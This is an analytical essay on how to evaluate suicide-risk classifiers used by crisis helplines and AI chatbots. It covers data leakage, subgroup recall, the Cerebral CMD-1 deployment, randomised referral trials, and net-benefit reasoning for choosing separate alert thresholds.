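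Copies of test material can also get into the training data in other ways. Qadir and colleagues used software to reword their segments and report a final dataset of 4,106 segments, about twice the original number. They write that they held the test set out completely, but if they reworded the segments before splitting them, the test set would contain paraphrases of training examples. Broadbent and colleagues first adapted their network to SafeUT's language by training it on 120,000 of the service's conversations. They don't say whether they left out the ones they later used for testing. This stage didn't use the labels, so any advantage from an overlap was probably small.

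Developers should also train on earlier conversations and test on later ones, because they will always use the classifier on conversations from after its training. A random split hides the effect of new slang and new problems. Low and colleagues left out 2020 and 2021 to avoid concerns specific to the pandemic. That was reasonable for comparing methods, but a helpline would still have needed its classifier in those years. Testing a model trained on 2019 conversations on those from 2020 would have shown how well it works after a sudden change.

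A test at another service is harder still, since the people, counsellors and labels may all be different. Low and colleagues used both helpline conversations and Reddit posts, but they retrained their word-list models for each. Their similarity method needed no training and did about equally well on both, with average AUCs of 0.82 and 0.83 when it used many phrases. That is encouraging, but recognising a post's topic is much easier than judging danger. Verily's crisis filter, by contrast, raised far more false alarms on messages from outside its own dataset.

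Developers can estimate a detector's precision at the natural base rate without reading millions of messages. They can measure recall on a set with many true cases, measure the false-alarm rate on a large random sample, and combine the two with the usual formula for precision. If the true cases all come from an older classifier, though, the recall estimate can be too high. Suppose the old classifier finds 70% of true cases, and the new one finds 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. Testing only on cases the old classifier found would give a recall of 95%, but the new classifier's actual recall is about 79%. Some of the cases should therefore come from other sources, such as users' own reports or an audit of unflagged chats.

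### Whom the average leaves out

A classifier can perform well overall and still perform badly for one group. Suppose a test includes 1,000 true cases, 900 in standard English and 100 in a dialect. If recall is 92% for the first group and 60% for the second, overall recall is still 89%. Measuring the second group's recall accurately takes more data than most teams have. If a group sends 5% of all messages and has the same base rate as everyone else, a random sample would need about 4 million messages to contain 100 of its true cases, so a developer would have to sample from that group separately.

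None of the four studies reports recall separately by age, gender or dialect. Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic information and warn that their results may not apply to people whose backgrounds differ from those of SafeUT's users. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards girls and women, who also made up 71% of the Instagram sample and 79% of Crisis Text Line's users. Most of the people in these three datasets were also under 25, so the results are a poor guide to how well a classifier would detect danger in, for example, an older man.

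Qadir and colleagues found that boys and young men used more joking language about suicide, while non-binary participants disclosed their own experiences more often. A model trained on data with this pattern could too often classify boys' genuine disclosures as jokes. The paper doesn't report errors by gender, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

Low and colleagues note that a model trained on Western social media may misread people who express distress through physical complaints or indirect speech, as is normal in their culture. Spelling is a problem too. In an invented krisenchat session, the network gave little weight to a misspelled phrase that meant a relationship had ended. Thomas and colleagues first take this as a sign that typing errors don't confuse the network, but later say in their limitations that it shows the network doesn't fully understand misspelled language. The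 second reading seems more likely, because a break-up is relevant to the person's distress.

Public benchmarks don't fill these gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer health queries from six public benchmarks used to evaluate health chatbots. Only 4.6% of the queries concerned older adults and 6.4% children, and 96.4% were in English. Suicidal ideation appeared in 73 queries, or 0.39%. That share is higher than OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT messages, but the number of cases is small. Only nine of the 73 were in the newest group of benchmarks, which includes back-and-forth conversations. A chatbot that handled all nine well could still fail on about a third of similar queries.

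Passive ideation and fiction also need their own results. A person who wishes they wouldn't wake up is easier to miss than someone who describes a plan, and a single recall figure will mostly reflect whichever is more common in the test. At krisenchat, the ideation class combined the wish to be dead with non-specific thoughts of suicide, so its 65% recall doesn't show how well the network recognised passive ideation. A test should also include stories, song lyrics and essays about suicide, with labels that match the intervention.

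The table summarizes what each study reports. It covers only the first study by Low and colleagues, because the second used an uneven mix of cases.

| | Thomas and colleagues | Broadbent and colleagues | Qadir and colleagues | Low and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people in training and test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Test on a later period | No | Not stated | No | Not stated |
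| Natural base rate | No | Yes | No | No |
| Test on another service | No | No | No | Partly |
| Recall by age, gender or dialect | No | No | No | No |
| Whole conversations | Yes | Yes | Segments | Yes |
| Separate result for passive ideation | No | No | No | No |
| Separate result for jokes or fiction | No | No | Jokes | No |

### What the companies publish

The chatbot companies have far more conversations than any of these researchers, but they publish less about their detectors. OpenAI's figures mostly measure how ChatGPT responds. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the October 2025 model's responses counted as acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations, which it had identified as a weakness.

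OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, because a test that every model passes can't reveal improvement. This is a sensible way to compare versions, and OpenAI makes clear that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. But the results, like those of Anthropic's tests of Claude, don't measure how many people in crisis the classifiers miss. If a model responds well to a message that the classifier failed to flag, the user gets good advice, but no reviewer reads the conversation and no trusted contact hears about it.

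Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported on the kind of failure that the Youth AI Safety Institute found with new accounts. An expected alert may fail to arrive because the classifier missed the message, the score fell just short of the threshold, or a reviewer decided against sending it. Each problem needs a different solution, but outsiders can see only that no alert arrived, and only OpenAI has the records to identify the cause.

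OpenAI and Anthropic could publish much better evidence without releasing any conversations. They could give each classifier's recall and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, the number of true cases used to calculate each figure, and separate results for the main languages and age groups. They could also let an outside team choose the test messages and label them before seeing any scores. The companies would have good reason to keep a detailed list of missed phrases private, since people trying to avoid detection might learn something from it, but those people would learn very little from a recall figure.

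## Testing whether detection helps people

Recall measures how often a classifier agrees with the people who labelled the test messages. It doesn't measure whether the people the classifier flags later attempt suicide, or whether a service's response makes anyone safer. If clinicians can't predict suicide attempts, a classifier could match their labels perfectly and still predict attempts badly. Even if it predicted attempts well, the banner it triggers could fail to prevent any of them.

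Researchers have mostly tested whether classifiers agree with labels, because labels are the data they have. Even the study that Low and colleagues describe as a test of prospective validity predicts what Crisis Text Line's staff did, not anything the texter did later.

Claims about saved lives need a comparison group as well as follow-up. The literature review *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Strategies for Assessing Suicidal Behavior and Mental Illness* reports that China's Tree Hole programme, which uses software to search online for people at high risk, prevented 3,629 potential suicides. The review lists the underlying study as qualitative. Without a comparison group, the figure can at most count the people the programme tried to help.

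### Finding out what happened afterwards

Vanderbilt's hospital could check its suicide-risk model because its records showed patients' later visits. Anonymous services can't do this. About 3,800 people a month take a self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Van der Burgt (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, explains that because the service is anonymous, it can't determine how many test-takers follow its advice to get in touch, and it is even less likely to learn who later attempts suicide.

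To link its conversations to hospital and death records, a helpline would need texters' names, dates of birth or at least phone numbers. If 1 in 1,000 texters died by suicide within a year, a study would need 100,000 texters to include about 100 deaths. The helpline would have to make all of them identifiable, though many wrote because they thought they were anonymous.

Researchers could match the classifier's scores to people's outcomes without reading any conversations. The helpline would send the records office each person's identifying details and a random code, and send the researchers only the codes and the scores. The office would then send the researchers the codes with the outcomes. But the office would receive a list of people who had contacted a crisis line, and hospital records would miss any suicide attempt that nobody treated.

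Following volunteers is less intrusive. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests recruiting teenagers at high risk, for example from a psychiatric ward. They would answer short surveys several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to, and could donate their chatbot transcripts. Such a study could be much smaller because more participants would have suicidal thoughts. Its results would be less informative about people who have never told a doctor about such thoughts, and participants might write differently if they knew researchers would read their conversations.

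### Nine hours to ten minutes

The best-documented live test of a crisis classifier took place at Cerebral, an American telehealth company with more than 200,000 patients. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes how the company used the classifier, CMD-1, in October 2022 to scan 102,471 chat messages from 32,803 patients. CMD-1 searched for thoughts of suicide or homicide, domestic violence and self-injury. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also counted as crises.

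A filter first discarded any message that contained none of 275 words and phrases common in crises, which left 9,795 messages. A logistic regression model then scored these based on their words and short phrases. Every ten minutes, a program posted the newly flagged messages to a Slack channel. Crisis specialists read them there, could open the patient's record, and marked each flag as appropriate or not. A person reviewed every flag before anyone contacted the patient. Other staff kept passing on crisis messages they noticed themselves.

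Recall was 97.5% and precision was 66%, although daily precision ranged from 48% to 85%. That precision is high given that only 1 in 184 messages was a crisis. It was possible because the false-alarm rate across all messages was about 0.3%. The published rate of 3% covers only messages that got past the filter.

The recall figure is less certain. Specialists labelled every flagged message, but the team assumed that an unflagged message was safe unless someone at the company reported it. If staff had missed another 50 crises, recall would have been about 89%. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the crises that the filter blocked, with four in the text and 28 in a table. If 28 is correct, recall could not have been above 95%.

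The system's main achievement was faster review of patients' messages. On a typical day, the median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision was 8 to 13 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before. Nearly all of the remaining delay came before the alert appeared, and specialists usually dealt with it within a minute.

The before and after figures aren't fully comparable. The nine hours is a mean, which a few very long waits can raise, and it seems to cover chat messages in general rather than only crises. The improvement is so large that some of it is surely real. But the figures measure only the time until a specialist marked the flag, so they don't show how long it took to reach the patient, or whether anyone did.

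The study also didn't measure suicide attempts, emergency visits or hospital stays, and its authors leave health outcomes to future work. Cerebral was much better placed to study them than an anonymous helpline, because it knew who its patients were and held their medical records.

The evidence for Crisis Text Line's queue-sorting model has a similar gap. The CMD-1 paper reports that the model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. But sorting a queue doesn't add counsellors, so other people may wait longer. A full test would also measure what happened to them, including anyone in danger whom the model had wrongly moved down the queue.

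### Do people follow the referral?

A banner can help by getting someone to contact a person who can support them. In a review, Zuromski and colleagues, who work at Crisis Text Line, found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. The chatbot companies hold the data on who clicks. The review also cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported using a crisis line after a chatbot referred them. Some found the referral distressing.

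In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), one person described their frustration with an AI that kept telling them to call a helpline. They went to sleep without calling. Of all respondents, 16% reported simply going to sleep after talking to an AI. The study treats going to sleep as a sign that the immediate danger had eased. That is reasonable, but it could also mean that someone gave up on getting help that night.

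Two randomised trials have tested ways to make a referral more persuasive. The earlier one, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019), studied 1,580 users of Koko, an anonymous peer-support app. Koko's classifiers and moderators had identified their posts as possible crises. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. Koko also asked a random half how likely they were to use one, and offered those who said "not likely" short messages that addressed common worries about these services. For example, people who feared a police visit could read that fewer than 1% of helpline calls lead to one.

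About 11 hours later, 48.9% of people given the extra step reported having used a service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But only 41% of participants answered the follow-up. If none of the rest used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%. The rate is still higher with the extra step, but this result depends on people accurately reporting their own behaviour to the app that had urged them to get help.

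The Dutch trial measured behaviour more directly. Van der Burgt randomised 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had said they were unlikely to contact the 113 helpline. Each person chose a reason for their reluctance. Half then got a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, and half got the usual advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who got the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got the usual advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

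People who got the tailored message did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, so a trial that measured only intentions would have looked successful. The mixed results make it hard to recommend tailored messages confidently, but they cost little and neither trial found that they put people off.

Everyone in both trials got a referral, so neither trial can show whether a banner is better than no banner. Following a referral is useful only if the helpline helps. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. But people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better later anyway. Zuromski and colleagues found evidence of less distress in the short term among young people who use text services, but not enough evidence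 on suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

### When a person gets in touch

A service can also contact the user instead of waiting for them to call. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested this with Sona, a mental health chatbot. In the second phase, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used Sona for 30 days. Alerts came from either a question about suicidal thoughts in a standard depression questionnaire or a language model that read each finished conversation.

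There were 284 alerts about 172 people, and only 50 of the alerts came from conversations. Clinicians first tried to reach the person after an average of 11.5 minutes, but they reached only 73 people (42%), so response time alone would have made the service look much more successful than it was. In an earlier phase, when clinicians relied on phone calls and email, they reached 31%.

The clinicians completed 71 assessments. In 30, they found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts. In 40, they found recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts, but no current thoughts of suicide. In the remaining assessment, the person had current thoughts of suicide and a concrete plan. This person refused to make a safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach their emergency contact. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and local police visited. The person told them they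 did not intend to kill themselves, and nobody took them to hospital. The record cannot show whether the visit prevented an attempt or was unnecessary.

Of the 83 people who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered again after 30 days, 45 no longer reported them. This doesn't show that the alerts worked, because there was no comparison group and people often feel better a month after a bad period. The study mainly shows that a small team can run such a system and how many people the system will fail to reach.

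OpenAI has released even less about Trusted Contact. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company described "good adoption" but didn't say how many people had signed up or how often the feature sent alerts. A month later, the reporter of NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) asked a colleague to open a new account, and nothing during the sign-up mentioned the feature. Someone who doesn't find it in the settings before a crisis will have no contact to alert, however accurate the classifier is. OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest setting it up when a user who is typing seems suicidal.

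### How a response can do harm

An unwanted police visit can frighten or humiliate someone, and fear of one can keep people from asking for help. Among Koko users who gave a reason for being unlikely to use a crisis service, 42.5% chose not wanting the police called. A study that counts only the people an emergency call may have saved leaves out people who avoid the service because of such calls.

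Some responses to detection take away help that a person already has. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* describes Clare, a mental health chatbot that directs people to hotlines if it detects suicidality or severe distress, then blocks them from using it further. Its safety system deliberately flags too many people, and moderators check for mistakes. Blocking protects people from a bad answer by the chatbot, but someone who is correctly flagged and doesn't want to call a hotline may be left with nobody to talk to.

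An alert to a relative can expose a secret even if it contains no chat text. Trusted Contact notifies the recipient that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, which may be what the user wanted to hide. Letting adults choose the recipient reduces the danger considerably. Teenagers have less choice when alerts go to parents, and Zuromski and colleagues call for research on how to recognise when involving a parent would put a child at risk.

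A classifier can also do harm when it misses someone. Staff may assume that a person whose message wasn't flagged is safe, and read the message less carefully. At Cerebral, less careful reading would have hidden the classifier's misses, because the team relied on the same staff to report them. Users may also feel that a warm reply from a chatbot is enough support, and put off telling anyone else.

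The MPR News story describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025 after months of using ChatGPT as a therapist. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, though it is unclear whether she contacted it, and her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her mother believes she would have confided in other people if she hadn't had the chatbot. One death can't show whether her mother is right, but many tests would have scored the recommendation as a success.

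### Why one threshold can't serve two responses

How many false alarms a service should accept depends on what it does to the people it flags. Suppose that acting does an amount of good *B* for someone in danger and an amount of harm *H* to someone who isn't. If *p* is the risk at which acting is only just worthwhile, the expected good and harm are equal there:

*pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, so *H*/*B* = *p*/(1 − *p*).

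Net benefit is true flags minus false flags, with each false flag weighted by this ratio. Thomas and colleagues applied the measure at krisenchat. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) credits it to Vickers and Elkin, who proposed it in 2006.

A banner is a small nuisance, so a company might show one to anyone with at least a 2% chance of being in danger. The company would then be treating the harm of a false alarm as 2/98, or about a fiftieth, of the benefit of detecting someone in danger. A police visit can do serious harm. If a company would call the police only when the chance was at least 50%, it would be treating the harm and the benefit as equal. The table applies both weights to an invented classifier that scores 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in danger.

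| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Other people flagged | 900 | 10 |
| Precision | 9% | 80% |
| Net benefit of a banner, per 10,000 people | 72 | 40 |
| Net benefit of a police call, per 10,000 people | −810 | 30 |

The low threshold is clearly better for the banner. Using it for police calls would be far worse than never calling the police, which has a net benefit of zero. The high threshold makes police calls worthwhile, but if used for the banner, it would miss 50 more people in danger than the low one would. A company that uses both responses therefore needs two thresholds.

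*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives a quick check: acting on the flags is better than doing nothing only if their precision is higher than *p*. But the definition of a true case has to fit the response. At Sona, 41 of the 71 assessments (58%) found recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, so a call from a clinician was easy to justify. Only one (1.4%) found current suicidal thoughts, so sending the police after every alert would have been indefensible.

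Choosing *p* is a moral judgement, and it matters who makes it. For CMD-1, the developers asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one miss. After a discussion, the group settled on 20, which corresponds to a *p* of 1/21, or 4.8%. That seems sensible when a false alarm takes a specialist a minute to review. If the response were a police visit, the patients would bear the burden of false alarms, and they should have a say in choosing *p*.

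Net benefit also assumes that the response works. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) explains the measure using statins, and counts someone as a true positive if they would have had a heart attack or similar event without the drugs. Trials have shown that statins prevent some of these events. But if a banner helps nobody, a high net benefit only means that the company showed it to the right people.

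### Fair tests that leave nobody without help

Before launch, a service can run a classifier silently, scoring real conversations without showing staff the scores. This shows how many alerts to expect each hour without influencing anyone's judgement or treatment. Testing on old data isn't enough, as CMD-1's results show. It wrongly flagged 88% of the safe messages in a test on selected past messages, but 3% of the safe ones that passed the filter in live use. The past messages came largely from patients close to a crisis, so even the safe ones were hard to judge. The threshold may also have differed. The paper gives 0.01 for both tests, but the median safe message in live use scored 0.019, so that threshold should have flagged more than half of them.

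As with a holdout set, silent running is acceptable only if people still get all the care they would have had without the classifier. The trial should also be short, and an independent reviewer could immediately see the conversations with the very highest scores. The trial could then no longer measure what happens without an alert in those cases, but that loss is worth accepting.

A service could introduce the classifier in stages, with teams of counsellors starting in random order. Every team would get it eventually, and researchers could compare teams that had started with teams that hadn't in the same week, so a busy exam season wouldn't distort the result. This design is especially suited to testing queue sorting. Randomising individual texters within one queue wouldn't work, because moving one person up makes another wait, so the teams would also need separate queues.

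The best way to test banners and alerts is to offer everyone help and randomise only its form, as Koko and 113 did. A chatbot company could show every flagged user a helpline number and also offer a randomly chosen half of them a direct connection to a counsellor. Zuromski and colleagues call such a connection a warm handoff and want researchers to test whether it improves engagement and outcomes. This kind of trial can show which response to use, but not whether detection is better than no detection.

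People were asked for consent before the 113 trial began. Koko randomised users when they opened the app, under general terms that allowed it to share their posts for research. A service can't hold a long discussion about consent in an emergency, but it could ask people at sign-up whether they would join a trial comparing two kinds of help.

How large a trial must be depends on the outcome it measures. The table gives the approximate number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The rates are illustrative.

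| Outcome | Change | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting a helpline | 16% to 20% | 1,450 |
| Suicide attempt | 2% to 1.5% | 11,000 |
| Death by suicide | 0.1% to 0.075% | 220,000 |

A helpline could run the smallest of these trials in a few months. Only a very large service could use deaths as the outcome. By OpenAI's estimate, ChatGPT has more than enough users at risk, but it would be difficult to follow them up without building the kind of database that people in crisis have good reason to fear.

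### What outsiders can check now

Researchers outside the companies can test what a chatbot does by pretending to be a user in distress. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), a scripted user mentions suicidal thoughts, refuses help up to ten times and then changes the subject. The researchers record how many refusals it takes before the chatbot stops recommending outside help, whether its first reply names a specific service, and whether it later asks about the user's safety. Anyone can repeat such a test when a new version of the chatbot comes out. The Youth AI Safety Institute used a similar approach to check whether parents got alerts.

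These tests can expose a broken safeguard, but they use scripted users, who can't be helped or harmed. With real people, persistence could persuade some to call and drive others away, as it did the person who went to sleep. Outsiders also can't see how many real users got a banner, clicked on it or reached a counsellor. California requires referral counts, but these won't show whether anyone followed a referral.

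Helplines could help answer this question without identifying anyone. If each chatbot displayed its own phone number or web link for the same helpline, the helpline could count how many people came from each chatbot and how many stayed long enough to talk. Dividing the second count by the number of banners shown, which the company would have to publish, would give the share of banners that led to a conversation. This would miss people who called another number or confided in a friend, but it would be a much better measure than the number of banners alone.
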